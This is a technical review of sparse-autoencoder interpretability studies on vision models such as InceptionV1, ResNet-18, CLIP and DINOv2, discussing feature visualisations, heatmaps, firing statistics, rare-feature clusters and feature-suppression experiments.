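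To interpret a feature, Gorton divided the range from zero to its highest recorded activation into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs at random from each. Strong activations are rare, so a random sample of all the images that activate a feature would almost never include one. For example, if a feature's positive activations follow an exponential distribution, as those of neuron 379 roughly do, with a mean of one tenth of the maximum, about 63% fall in the lowest interval and only about 1 in 13,000 in the highest. A gallery of top images would show only the strong activations. Sampling equally from each interval shows whether a curve feature still responds to curves at 30% of its maximum or has switched to something different.

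However, the gallery no longer shows how common each kind of image is. If the lowest interval contained only noise and the other nine contained curves, nine tenths of the gallery would show curves, even though most of the feature's firing in the example above would be noise. Firing statistics would have to supply that information.

Gorton's stated reason for the method was to avoid "interpretability illusions". The term comes from a study of a language model, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). For one neuron in BERT's last layer, the sentences that activated it most suggested one meaning in one dataset and different meanings in others. Gorton's intervals protect against a slightly different problem, in which a feature behaves differently at lower activations in the same dataset. Detecting the BERT illusion would require repeating the search in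 other datasets, and Gorton used only ImageNet. That is a reasonable choice for describing how InceptionV1 handles the images it was built for, but the interpretations may not hold for other kinds of images, such as medical scans or drawings.

Gorton made the synthetic images by the method of Olah and colleagues, using a later software port of InceptionV1. A cross-check against the original showed that one of the port's normalisation layers differed enough to change the network's behaviour significantly, and Gorton corrected this before making the images. Synthetic images are made from a network's gradients and describe only that network, so without the correction they would have described the altered port instead of the original InceptionV1.

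### Features that no single neuron matches

In each of the five layers, Gorton compares one feature with the neuron most similar to it. For each, Gorton shows photographs from all ten intervals and a synthetic image. The features look consistent across the intervals, while the neurons are mostly vaguer or mixed. In layer conv2d1, for example, one feature responds to a gradual change in brightness. Earlier researchers had been unable to categorise the neuron most involved in it. The SAE splits that neuron's activity among features for brightness changes at several angles, colour contrasts, and edge-like patterns.

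A feature can also be more precise than a neuron that already seems understandable. One neuron in mixed3b responds to boundaries between objects, with a preference for fur on one side. The SAE appears to split this response into two features with the same orientation, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur. The difference would be easy to miss in a few top images, because many boundaries in ImageNet are the outlines of animals.

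Gorton repeated the drawn-curve experiment on the curve features. Some of the features have tuning curves close to those of the known neurons, while others respond most at orientations between the ones those neurons respond to most. I expect any method that looks for curves to find some, but drawn stimuli also let us measure the orientation at which each feature responds most. The responses at these in-between orientations are therefore better evidence for new curve detectors than a synthetic image of a curve would be.

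The drawings vary only in angle and radius, so they can't reveal a second response to something like fur. A weighted sum of two neighbouring curve neurons can also respond most at an angle between theirs, so the tuning curves show that the layer contains information about the missing orientations, but not that later layers use it.

### Neuron 359 and the double curve feature

Neuron 359 in mixed3b is one of the double curve detectors. Because it responds to curves at two very different angles, researchers suspected superposition, with two separate features sharing one neuron. Gorton looked at the three SAE features with the strongest weights on this neuron. One responds only to the left-facing curve and another only to the right-facing curve, as expected under superposition. The third responds to both curves, as the neuron does.

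Gorton suspected that this double feature was a failure of the SAE, and tested this by training two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the corresponding double feature fell, while those of the two single-curve features rose.

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose that a left curve produces the activation vector $c + l$ and a right curve produces $c + r$. The vectors $c$, $l$ and $r$ are perpendicular and have length one, and $c$ is the part that the two curves share. An SAE could represent these activations in either of two ways:

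| Dictionary | Features active on a left curve | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for each curve | $(c+l)/\sqrt{2}$, with activation $\sqrt{2}$ | $1.41\lambda$ |
| A double feature and two remainders | $c$ and $l$, each with activation 1 | $2\lambda$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector perfectly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is $0.59\lambda$ lower for separate curves. When $\lambda$ is small, this difference is small too, and training may not remove the double feature. As the SAE moves from the second dictionary to the first, the double feature's activation falls from 1 to 0 and the left-curve feature's rises from 1 to 1.41. Gorton's measurements changed in the same directions.

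The rise in the single-curve features is important because an L1 penalty shrinks activations in general, so a fall in the double feature alone would have proved little. Gorton multiplied each activation by the length of its decoder column, so the change cannot be explained by longer columns making up for smaller activations.

The experiment makes it likely that the double feature is at least partly an artefact of training, but a higher penalty doesn't always give a more accurate dictionary. If two unrelated things always appeared together, merging them into one feature would, by the same arithmetic, reduce the penalty term from $2\lambda$ to $1.41\lambda$. This is less of a concern for two curves that face different ways and seldom occupy the same place. The evidence also comes from only three SAEs and one neuron, and the double feature weakened as the penalty rose but did not disappear.

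Visualisations, photographs and tuning curves can't show whether a different SAE could represent the same InceptionV1 activations without the double feature. A synthetic visualisation would show two curves, the photographs would contain curves at both angles, and a tuning curve would have two peaks. These results would be correct, because the feature responds to both angles, but they only describe $z_k(x)$, the feature's activation as a function of the image, for one trained SAE. Whether another SAE could do without the feature depends on the rest of the dictionary and on how training went, so Gorton could only investigate it by training other SAEs and comparing them.

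### Chosen examples and missing branches

Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without systematically assessing how typical they are. Gorton also compares the synthetic images with photographs by eye, so the report gives no rate of agreement.

Another limitation is that the main SAE for mixed3b covers only part of the layer. From mixed3a onwards, each InceptionV1 layer has several parallel branches with filters of different sizes. To save compute, Gorton trained this SAE only on the branch with 5 × 5 filters, assuming that most features would stay within one branch. In a later SAE trained on the whole layer, however, many features seemed to be spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated on the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and some features had almost none.

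Curve features were among the most concentrated on the 5 × 5 branch, so they are probably the least affected. Gorton argues that the features already found remain valid, but SAEs trained on one branch will miss features hidden by superposition across branches. A synthetic image for a feature from a single-branch SAE shows only what activates that branch's share of the feature, so an image of the whole-layer version might look somewhat different.

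### SALVE: pictures, heatmaps and edits

Flovik's December 2025 study added a test of the effects of changing the network. It used the convolutional classifier ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, both adapted to the ten-class dataset Imagenette. For ResNet-18, the SAE's input is one vector of 512 numbers per image, averaged over all positions in the last convolutional layer. The encoder has no ReLU, so features can have negative activations and don't lose their gradient by becoming inactive.

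Flovik selected features by their average activation on each class. The study's only synthetic image is for a feature associated with golf balls. The image starts as noise, develops circular shapes, and ends with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. This is a fairly easy test because Flovik had chosen the feature for its strong activation on golf balls, in a network that only had to distinguish ten classes, so almost any readable image would have contained something from a golf ball photograph.

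The averaged vector has no positions, so there is no direct activation heatmap to compare with the picture. Flovik instead calculates one from gradients, in a method called Grad-FAM. If $F^m_{ij}$ is the output of channel $m$ at position $(i,j)$ in a convolutional layer with $P$ positions, the heatmap is

$$H_{ij} = \Big|\sum_m \beta_m F^m_{ij}\Big|, \qquad \beta_m = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial F^m_{ij}}.$$

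Each weight $\beta_m$ measures how strongly a channel affects the feature, and the heatmap shows where the influential channels are active. In ResNet-18, only an average and a linear encoder separate the last convolutional layer from the feature, so for that layer the values inside the absolute-value signs add up exactly to the feature's activation, apart from an offset. But each position depends on a large part of the image, so a bright area may not mark the pixels responsible for the activation. Taking absolute values also makes a region that lowers the activation look the same as one that raises it.

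On a photograph of a golf ball and club, the most active feature's heatmap covered the main subject. Another feature's heatmap highlighted the ball's surface, and two more covered parts of the club. These heatmaps are consistent with the synthetic image, though the photograph is of the same class.

Flovik then edited the classifier's final weights. If $w_{ij}$ connects activation $j$ to class $i$, and $c_j$ is entry $j$ of the feature's decoder direction, the new weight is

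$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max\big(0,\; 1 \pm \alpha\,|c_j|\big).$$

A minus sign suppresses the feature and a plus sign enhances it. Suppressing the main church feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely changed accuracy on other classes. In a photograph with both a church and a golf ball, suppressing this feature changed the prediction from church to golf ball.

This is good evidence that the church feature is connected with the network's recognition of churches. It is only indirect evidence about a synthetic picture, because the edit uses the decoder direction and the picture uses the encoder. The edit also scales down every activation on which the feature has weight, including anything other features contribute to those activations. Flovik obtained similar results by adding a multiple of the decoder direction to the activations, which changes the feature's contribution more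 directly.

Suppressing a feature can show how much it matters for each class, which its top images don't show. The top photographs for a feature associated with towers include both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, perhaps because the network can also recognise a church by things like steeples and stained glass. Flovik doesn't show a synthetic image for this feature, although one would have been a more informative test than the golf ball.

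The study is also relevant to the doubt about neuron 359. Flovik trained ten SAEs from different random starting points, and they learned different sets of features. Yet suppressing the main church feature in each had almost the same effect on accuracy, so the network's dependence on something church-like was stable across the SAEs. When the sparsity penalty was too low, several features responded to the same class, and when it was too high, some class features never became active.

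### Universal SAEs: one picture for each model

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) used synthetic images to compare models. They trained one dictionary of 6,144 features for three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns to match images with text) and an ImageNet classifier. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same code. At each training step, they encoded one model's activations and used the result to reconstruct the activations of all three. This encourages feature $k$ to mean the same thing in every model.

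Thasarathan and colleagues optimise a separate image of a chosen feature for each of three models, using MACO to keep the images close to natural ones. They then compare the images with one another and with heatmaps on photographs. The examples include curves, crosses, round objects and keypads. Simple patterns appear at a larger scale for DINOv2 than for the other two models. The heatmaps for the curve feature support this, since DINOv2 responds more strongly than the others to large curves.

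The two kinds of evidence also agree for some features that only SigLIP uses. One fires on star shapes and on the word "star", even when the word is only partly visible. Its synthetic image contains stars and printed text, which makes sense for a model trained to connect pictures with language.

Thasarathan and colleagues describe a feature that they call "brown grass". Its heatmaps cover grass, but for some of the models the synthetic image includes birds. The researchers suggest that animals also influence the feature, which is plausible because attention mixes information between patches. But the birds might instead affect the feature only in the unusual image that the optimiser produced, and have little effect in photographs. Masking the birds in real photographs and measuring the activation on the grass would help to decide between these explanations, but the researchers don't report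 such a test.

Differences between the models' images are also hard to interpret, because feature $k$ doesn't always fire in the same places in each model. Thasarathan and colleagues measured how often a feature that fired on a patch in one model also fired on it in both of the others. Overall, this happened for about 27% of firings in DINOv2, 34% in SigLIP and 33% in the classifier, but for 50% to 80% among the most important features. When two synthetic images differ, the models may represent the same thing in different ways, or the feature may represent somewhat different things in each.

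Joint training also affects which features exist. Depending on the model, only 23% to 38% of the universal features had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.5 between decoder directions) in an SAE trained on that model alone. As with the double curve feature, we can't tell from a clear picture whether a feature would still appear under a different training procedure.

A limited search found no study that scores synthetic visualisations of many SAE features against the natural images that activate those features most strongly. Gorton, Flovik, and Thasarathan et al. all rely on selected examples.

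## Features of CLIP's class token: top images and firing statistics

In his 2024 study of CLIP, Hugo Fry also interprets selected examples, but he adds statistics on every feature in the dictionary, which show that the selected features were far from typical. *Module saev*, the documentation for a package that trains SAEs on vision transformers, lists the study as the first public work of its kind. Researchers have since used larger datasets and other types of SAE, so Fry's figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the large group of very rare features he found is still a puzzle.

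### One vector for each photograph

Fry trained the SAE on layer 22 of CLIP's large vision transformer, because a late layer should represent more abstract things. The training data was ImageNet's training set of roughly one million photographs. The class token's vector has 1,024 numbers. The main SAE has 64 times as many features (65,536), and a second SAE has 16 times as many (16,384).

Class-token features can represent properties of a whole image, like its country or period, but they have no activation heatmap. If a feature fires on a photograph of a dog with a web address printed across it, the activation doesn't show which one caused it. Masking each in turn would help, but Fry doesn't report doing this.

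The main SAE had an L0 of 26 and reproduced 86% of the variance, which was less than Fry wanted. Even so, when CLIP matched ImageNet photographs with captions made from their class names, its loss was lower with the reconstruction (1.775) than with its own activations (1.895). One reader suggested that the missing 14% was mostly information that helps on CLIP's much larger training set but not on ImageNet. Fry guessed that small errors push apart classes that CLIP represents almost identically, such as ImageNet's 118 kinds of dog. Neither tested these ideas. In 2025, Prisma's developers, who make an open-source toolkit for interpreting vision models, also found that SAE reconstructions sometimes lower a model's loss. A low loss on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has kept everything the model represents.

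### Names from sixteen photographs

Fry named each feature from the 16 photographs that activated it most. Some of the names are surprisingly abstract. The photographs for "Italy" include one of Italian writing and one of a dog, with a watermark from a website ending in ".it". Those for "animals eating other animals" share that relationship rather than a species. Other features seemed to respond to Harry Potter, the 1950s, rain, museum exhibits, or the coloured fringes that a lens can produce.

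The galleries also show traces of the probe dataset. "Italy" has several ambulances and "Harry Potter" has several bridges, and Fry attributes both to ImageNet. ImageNet has classes for ambulances and bridges but none for Italy or Harry Potter, so its most Italian-looking photographs have to come from other classes. Fry's label for the first feature is more plausible than "ambulances", because an ambulance feature wouldn't be expected to fire on the dog, but someone who didn't know about ImageNet's classes might choose "ambulances". The gallery can't show whether ambulances also raise the activation a little. Photographs of ambulances from other countries would be a better test.

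Ranking a dataset's images by how strongly they activate a feature always gives a top 16, even if no image contains what the feature responds to. Lim and colleagues trained features on ImageNet, then looked for the images that most activated them in several datasets. When another dataset contained a feature's concept, the top images showed it. When it didn't, the average activation was low or the images had no clear theme. A confusing set of top images can therefore mean that the feature is uninterpretable or that the dataset lacks its concept, and low activations suggest the second.

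Fry chose these features because they were interesting or amusing, so they don't show how common such features are. Fry's web app had a less selective test, a game in which players guessed the input image from its active features. One reader thought this was the only interpretability result in the study that nobody could dismiss as cherry-picked. However, Fry didn't report how often players guessed correctly.

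### The tennis image and the letters "ATP"

Fry recognised that a feature might respond to something that merely accompanies its apparent subject. To check for this, Fry used software from the company Leap Labs to make synthetic visualisations for four features: tennis, Border Terriers, mushrooms, and birds on branches or in foliage.

The tennis image contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters "ATP", the initials of the Association of Tennis Professionals. These letters make it unlikely that the feature responds only to green courts or people in white clothes. They also suggest that CLIP, which learned from images and captions together, uses written words to recognise tennis. However, the letters often appear around tennis, such as on banners and scoreboards. The optimisation didn't separate the sport from the things that usually surround it, perhaps because CLIP's feature doesn't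 either.

All four features have a concrete subject, so these tests were fairly easy. The "Italy" feature would have been a more informative test, because an image full of ambulances would have cast doubt on its name, while one with Italian words and no ambulances would have supported it.

Fry judged that the method required too much computation and depended too heavily on its settings to use on a whole dictionary. At a hypothetical one minute per image, 65,536 features would take about 45 days. The dependence on settings is more serious because someone has to decide which settings give the right picture. If they decide by looking at the top photographs, the synthetic image is no longer an independent check on those photographs.

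Fry also tried to name features with CLIP's text encoder, by mapping a feature's encoder direction into the space where CLIP compares images with captions and finding the closest ImageNet class names. The names didn't explain the features, and the decoder directions worked no better. Fry spent less than a day on this, so it isn't strong evidence against the approach. The directions also came from a layer before CLIP's final output, and the later processing may change what they mean.

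### Firing rate, mean activation and label entropy

Fry measured the fraction of 524,288 images on which each feature fired and plotted these rates as a histogram on a logarithmic scale. A value of −2 means that a feature fired on 1% of images. A feature that fired on a single image has a value of about −5.7, the lowest possible for a feature that fired at all. Every feature fired at least once, so none was dead. With an L0 of 26, the average feature fired on 26/65,536 of the images, or about 208.

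The second statistic was the conditional mean activation. Lim and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of the SAE's confidence and think features with high values are more likely to be meaningful.

The third was label entropy, which Lim and colleagues credit to Fry. Let $S_c$ be the sum of a feature's activations on images of class $c$. Then

$$p_c = \frac{S_c}{\sum_{c'} S_{c'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c .$$

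With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. If 90% of the activation is in one class and 10% in another, the entropy is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.137 + 0.332$, or about 0.47 bits.

| How the activation is spread | Label entropy |
|---|---|
| All in one class | 0 bits |
| 90% in one class, 10% in another | 0.47 bits |
| Evenly over the 118 dog classes | 6.9 bits |
| Evenly over all 1,000 classes | 10.0 bits |

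The measure uses total activation, so a few images with strong activations can count as much as many with weak ones. For example, fifty images of one class with an activation of 1 each and five images of another with an activation of 10 each give a 50/50 split, which is an entropy of 1 bit.

A feature that fires at random tends to have high entropy, but so do many coherent features, because ImageNet's labels name objects. If the "Italy" feature spread its activation evenly over 32 classes, from ambulances to dogs, its entropy would be 5 bits. A feature for pixelated pictures could fire on any class and approach 10 bits. Fry found that dog features had unusually high entropy because their top images mixed breeds. Lim and colleagues found that, among their more interpretable features, those with low entropy tended to represent a specific class, while one with higher entropy represented a style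 that its images shared.

Lim and colleagues therefore also calculate the standard deviation of the class numbers, since ImageNet gives related classes nearby numbers. An even spread over the dog classes, which are consecutive, has a standard deviation of about 34, compared with 289 for an even spread over all 1,000 classes. The measure separates a general dog feature from noise, but it wouldn't help with "Italy", whose classes have little in common.

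Entropy also depends on how many images go into the calculation. A feature that fires on $n$ images can't have an entropy above $\log_2 n$, because those images belong to at most $n$ classes. At a firing rate of 1 in 10,000, a feature would fire on about 52 images in Fry's dataset, so its entropy could be at most 5.7 bits. Entropy calculated from only the top 16 images can't exceed 4 bits. A score of 5 bits could therefore be close to the maximum for a rare feature but quite low for a common one.

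### Thousands of features that fire together

When Fry plotted all three statistics together, the features formed two groups, separated most clearly by mean activation. Almost all the features were in the group with low mean activation. These fired rarely and had high label entropy, so Fry described their firing as random. The smaller group had stronger activations and included some features with both high firing rates and high entropy. Those features could be responding to a shared style or, in SAEs trained on patches, to a position in the image.

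Fry compared the first group to the "ultralow density cluster" that researchers at Anthropic had reported in language models. In *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning* (2024), Templeton, Batson and Henighan recall that most features in their very wide SAEs ended up in this cluster. These features fired very rarely and had no obvious interpretation.

The encoder vectors in Fry's cluster were nearly parallel, so Fry concluded that the whole cluster represents a single feature. If the vectors are exactly parallel, we can write each one as $s_k u$, where $u$ is the shared direction and $s_k$ is a positive length. Feature $k$ then fires when

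$$u \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) > -\frac{b_k}{s_k}.$$

Every feature activates when the same number exceeds that feature's own threshold, so an image that lies far enough along $u$ activates all of them. In the SAE with 16,384 features, Fry found one image that activated 6,458, or 39.42% of the dictionary, although the L0 was about 26.

Such an image shows that the features don't fire independently. If 16,000 features each fired independently on 1 image in 10,000, an image would activate 1.6 of them on average, and thousands would essentially never fire together. The cluster's firing may be unrelated to ImageNet's classes, but its features are closely related to one another. Label entropy can't reveal this because it is computed for each feature separately. Top images might reveal it, because features with exactly parallel encoder vectors rank the images they fire on in the same order and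 would therefore have nearly identical top images.

L0 doesn't reveal it either. In a set of 524,288 images, an image with 6,458 active features adds only about 0.012 to the average. For example, if 999 images in every 1,000 activate 20 features and the remaining one activates 6,020, L0 is exactly 26, although no image activates 26 features. A histogram of active features per image would show the problem, as would the maximum.

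### Explanations for the cluster

Fry's explanation was that ImageNet is too narrow. It has only 1,000 classes, and more than one image in ten shows a dog, while CLIP learned from a far larger and more varied collection. A small number of features might be enough to reconstruct CLIP's activations on ImageNet, which would make the others unnecessary. Fry also thought the expansion factor was too high, but the SAE with a quarter as many features gave very similar results. That doesn't support this second explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because the smaller dictionary may still have been too large.

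A narrow set of images can't explain a similar cluster found in a language model. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on a small language model's activations from two billion tokens. About 60% of its features fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000. Almost all of these had nearly parallel encoder vectors, and a single input activated 95% of them. A narrow set of images could still help explain why Fry's cluster contained an even larger share of the dictionary.

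The replication also shows why "a single feature" may be misleading. The rare features responded to the same thing because their encoder vectors were similar, but they added different things to the reconstruction because their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions. Fry reports only the similarity of the encoder vectors, so the same could be true of the CLIP features. In the language model, the rare features contributed little. Without them, the reconstruction preserved 91% of the model's performance instead of 92%.

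A reader of the replication suggested that these features are gradually becoming dead. When a useless feature fires, the L1 penalty pushes its encoder weights towards firing less. Many such features could end up with the same encoder direction, one in which nearly all the data lies on one side. Since a feature's weights change only when it fires, the process slows as the feature gets rarer. This would explain the parallel encoder vectors, the scattered decoder vectors and the lack of clear meaning. After an attempt to remove the shared direction from the SAE, the rare features clustered around a new one, which also fits this explanation.

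On this account, rare features should become steadily rarer during training. Anthropic found that longer training eliminated more of them. But in the replication, the rare features started to fire more often late in training, and many rose above 1 token in 100,000. The code had been resetting features below that rate, which makes the trend hard to interpret. Another SAE with a different random starting point also found almost the same shared direction, so the direction probably depends on the model or its data as well as on chance in training.

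I think the reader's account is more convincing than Fry's because it explains why the encoder vectors are parallel, whereas a narrow dataset explains only why there might be spare features. Both could be right, since a narrow dataset could produce the useless features that then begin to die. Fry also used "ghost grads", which give dead features a substitute gradient so that they can start firing again. This may have turned some dead features into extremely rare ones. If so, the absence of dead features is weak evidence of how much of the dictionary was useful.

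Fry planned to repeat the work on a larger dataset. *A Suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs with 65,536 features trained on 4.5 million images from LAION-2B, a very large collection from the web. However, these SAEs also use a different version of CLIP, all 257 of its tokens and a TopK rule, so if their rare features behaved differently, we couldn't attribute the difference to the dataset.

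Lim and colleagues kept ImageNet and the L1 penalty but used patch tokens as well as the class token, which gave them nearly 200 times as many vectors per image. They still found a large cluster of rare, weak features, and many of those with high entropy were uninterpretable. A shortage of training vectors therefore probably does not fully explain Fry's cluster.

### How sparse later vision SAEs are

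Fry took an L0 of 26 and the absence of dead features as signs that the SAE had learned sparse representations. Prisma's developers later found that effective vision SAEs can have many more active features than language SAEs, but the number depends heavily on training. When Joseph and colleagues cut the L1 penalty tenfold for the second layer of a smaller CLIP, the average number of active features on the class token rose from 3.7 to 89. Fry's figure is within that range, though it comes from a much later layer, where the class token has had more chance to gather information.

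A low L0 is also ambiguous without a measure of reconstruction. An SAE with half the L0 of another may represent the activations more efficiently, or it may lose more of their information.

Many recent SAEs fix the number of active features per image in advance, so it isn't a finding. For class-token features, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses a TopK SAE that allows 64 of its 30,000 features to be active on each image. No image can activate thousands of features in such an SAE, but the limit is the same for a blank wall and a crowded street. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) objects that a fixed number may not suit every region of CLIP's representation. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an average of about five active visual features with CLIP, but it connects CLIP to a language model and counts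 features across layers, so its figure isn't comparable with Fry's.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that setting L0 incorrectly makes language-model SAEs learn incorrect features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach et al. (2025) found that sparsity and a wide dictionary had the most influence on whether each feature represented a single thing. Fry's worry about an oversized dictionary could still be right, because a wider dictionary may contain both cleaner features and more useless ones.

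### Telling rare features from useless ones

Researchers generally treat a large cluster of very rare features as a by-product of training to prevent. Gao and colleagues changed their training procedure so that few features died even in their largest SAEs. That result concerns dead features, so it doesn't directly show what the nearly parallel features in Fry's SAE were.

Whether a feature reappears in another SAE gives some indication of whether to trust it. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained from different random starting points. The dictionaries differed considerably overall, but the most frequently active features were consistent. *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* reports a similar division in language models between features with a close match in a larger dictionary and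 features without one. It tentatively suggests that the unmatched features are dead or noise.

However, a low firing rate alone isn't a good reason to discard a feature. The replication's author acknowledged that resetting every feature that fired on fewer than 1 token in 100,000 would also have removed genuine features for very rare things. In vision, the firing rate also depends on the probe dataset. A feature for X-ray images could almost never fire on ImageNet but fire constantly on a hospital's archive. Before calling such a feature useless, someone would need to check whether its encoder vector is nearly parallel to thousands of others, and search for its top activators in a dataset where its subject might appear.

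## Patch features in CLIP and DINOv2: heatmaps and interventions

Stevens et al. and Lim et al. trained SAEs on patch tokens, so they could make heatmaps of where in an image each feature fired, which Fry's class-token features lack. Both groups also changed features inside the model to see how this affected its output.

### From patch activations to a heatmap

To make a heatmap for feature $k$, a program encodes every patch vector in an image and puts each activation $z_{j,k}$ back at the position of patch $j$. It then divides the activations by a constant $M$, stretches each one over its square of the image, and overlays the result on the photograph as a transparent colour:

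$$h_j = \frac{z_{j,k}}{M}.$$

If $M$ is the highest activation in that image, every image where the feature fires has at least one patch at full brightness. Suppose a feature's highest activation in the whole probe dataset is 20, and it reaches 15 on a dog's nose in one photograph and 0.5 on a carpet in another. Scaling per image makes the nose and the carpet look equally bright, so a viewer may try to explain a response that is close to zero.

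If $M$ is the feature's maximum over the dataset, the nose gets 0.75 and the carpet 0.025. Brightness can now be compared across photographs, but weak firing almost disappears. Chiaburu and colleagues scale each feature this way and convert the result to whole numbers from 0 to 10, so in the example every activation below 1 becomes 0. If most of a feature's firing is weak, as it was for the curve neurons in InceptionV1, most of that firing will be missing from the map. The scale also depends on a single patch, the strongest in the dataset. Under either rule, equal brightness in two features' maps doesn't mean equal activation.

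Lim and colleagues multiply each patch's pixels by the feature's activation on that patch, which leaves inactive patches black. This makes it easier to see what the active patches have in common, such as yellow flowers, but it hides the surrounding patches, which can also affect the active ones through attention.

A coarse grid also limits a heatmap's precision. A bird's eye and the base of its beak can fall in the same square, and smoothing the map for display doesn't separate them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* uses a classifier with only a 7 × 7 grid and tests how well the brightest square locates what a feature responds to. Blurring the image at that square lowered the activation of eight selected features by 0.31 on average. Blurring the 3 × 3 block around it lowered the activation by 1.58, compared with 0.29 for a block elsewhere in the image.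 The brightest square was in roughly the right place, but much of what drove the features lay in the squares next to it.

### Ranking images by their patches

Besides the maximum and the mean, a third way to score an image is to count the patches where the feature is active. The table gives all three scores for three images of 196 patches each. Unlisted patches have zero activation.

| Image | Active patches | Maximum | Mean | Patches above 0.2 |
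|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 patch at 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 1 |
| B | 40 patches at 2 | 2 | 0.41 | 40 |
| C | 100 patches at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 100 |

The maximum puts A first, the mean puts B first, and the count puts C first. For a feature that responds to dogs' noses, the maximum could select a distant dog with one very clear nose, while the mean would favour close-ups in which the nose fills many patches. Someone who saw only the close-ups might name the feature "close-up portraits". The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a single anomalous patch is enough to put an image in the gallery.

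Recent studies use all three rules. Lim and colleagues rank reference images by the mean but count patches above 0.2 to decide which features are active in an image. Chiaburu and colleagues use the mean to select each feature's top ten images and the maximum to compute image-level codes. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study image-generating models and use the maximum. For each feature, they take the strongest patch from each image and keep the 64 strongest of these. They leave out features that fire in fewer than 64 images.

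The software documented in *Module saev* ranks patches instead of scoring images. It finds the 128 patches with the highest activations and displays the distinct images they came from. If a feature fires strongly on 40 patches in each image, three or four images could fill the list, and the gallery may look very consistent simply because it shows so few images.

### Comparing CLIP with DINOv2

Stevens and colleagues trained one SAE on CLIP and another on DINOv2, each with 24,576 features. The training data was 100 million patch vectors from ImageNet photographs, taken from the eleventh of each model's twelve layers. They chose the sparsity penalty and learning rate by inspecting the resulting features, which probably favoured SAEs with readable galleries.

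They also selected the features by hand. In their interface, a person highlights some patches in a photograph, and the program adds up the SAE codes of those patches. It then shows the features with the largest totals, along with other images that strongly activate each one. This quickly finds features that are active on, say, a bird's wing. But a feature that fires all over the photograph can also have a large total, so the person still has to judge which are specific to the wing.

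One CLIP feature fired on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag, and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A similar feature for Germany fired on the Brandenburg Gate but not on the Belgian flag, and one for the United States fired on a portrait of George Washington but not on one of Louis XIV. The images that didn't activate these features would be missing from a gallery of top images. They make "South America", "flags" and "old portraits" less plausible as interpretations, though each comparison used only a few pictures.

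Stevens and colleagues then looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2. Heatmaps showed the best candidate firing on the chosen Brazilian photographs, but its top ImageNet images were of lamps, so they rejected it. But ImageNet may contain few Brazilian scenes, so the lamps alone don't justify the rejection. It would be convincing if the lamps activated the feature much more strongly than the Brazilian photographs did.

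Stevens and colleagues found a similar contrast for accidents. A CLIP feature fired on crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoon crashes, while the closest DINOv2 feature fired on only some of them, and the images that activated it most strongly didn't show crashes. They conclude that learning from captions gives CLIP abstract concepts that hold across visual styles, and that DINOv2 learns features tied more closely to appearance.

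The explanation is plausible, since captions often name a country or an event that looks different every time. But the comparison started with CLIP features that looked interesting and checked for matches in DINOv2, so it could only find things that DINOv2 lacks. DINOv2 might also spread "Brazil" over several features, or represent it in the class token, which these SAEs didn't take as input. The two models were also trained on different images, so even a real difference might not come from the captions.

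### Suppressing features in classification and segmentation

Stevens and colleagues argue that people should be able to understand an interpretation and test it with a controlled experiment. They compare this to genetics, where researchers learn what a gene does by disabling it and observing the organism. A heatmap that explains a prediction gives a hypothesis but no obvious way to test it. With an SAE, researchers can run an experiment by removing a feature's decoder direction from the model's activations, without any retraining.

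Their procedure encodes an activation vector $x$, changes one number in the code, and decodes the result. It then adds back the original reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. If feature $k$ changes from $z_k$ to $z'_k$, the new vector is

$$x' = (x - \hat{x}) + \hat{x}' = x + (z'_k - z_k)\,w_k .$$

The SAE's reconstruction error cancels out, so it can't by itself change the model's output. The modified vectors then pass through the rest of the model.

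Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's class token to distinguish 200 bird species, and it reached 79.9% accuracy. For segmentation, they trained a linear layer to give each DINOv2 patch one of 151 labels, such as "sand" or "car". Its mean intersection over union was 35.1%. This measure divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, then averages over the labels. The score is well below those of the best systems, but good enough for this kind of test.

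| Suppressed feature | Original prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue feathers | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
| Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird |
| Black necklace | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow |
| Sand | Sand | "Earth, ground" and water |
| Bed | Bed and pillows | Table and pillows |

In each bird example, the new species resembles the old one but lacks the marking that the feature seemed to represent. In the segmentation examples, the rest of the picture kept roughly the same labels, even though the researchers suppressed the feature at every patch. Suppressing a feature that seemed to represent cars also removed a van, which suggests that "car" was too narrow a name.

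Stevens and colleagues take the unchanged regions as a sign that the features are independent in practice. Part of this result follows from the equation. If suppression means setting the feature to zero, then $x' = x$ at every patch where the feature was already inactive, and only attention in the last layer can spread a change to those patches. Suppressing a sand feature that fires only on sand would therefore leave the sky unchanged even if the feature's direction overlapped heavily with a sky feature's. Suppressing one of two features active on the same patch would be a harder test of independence.

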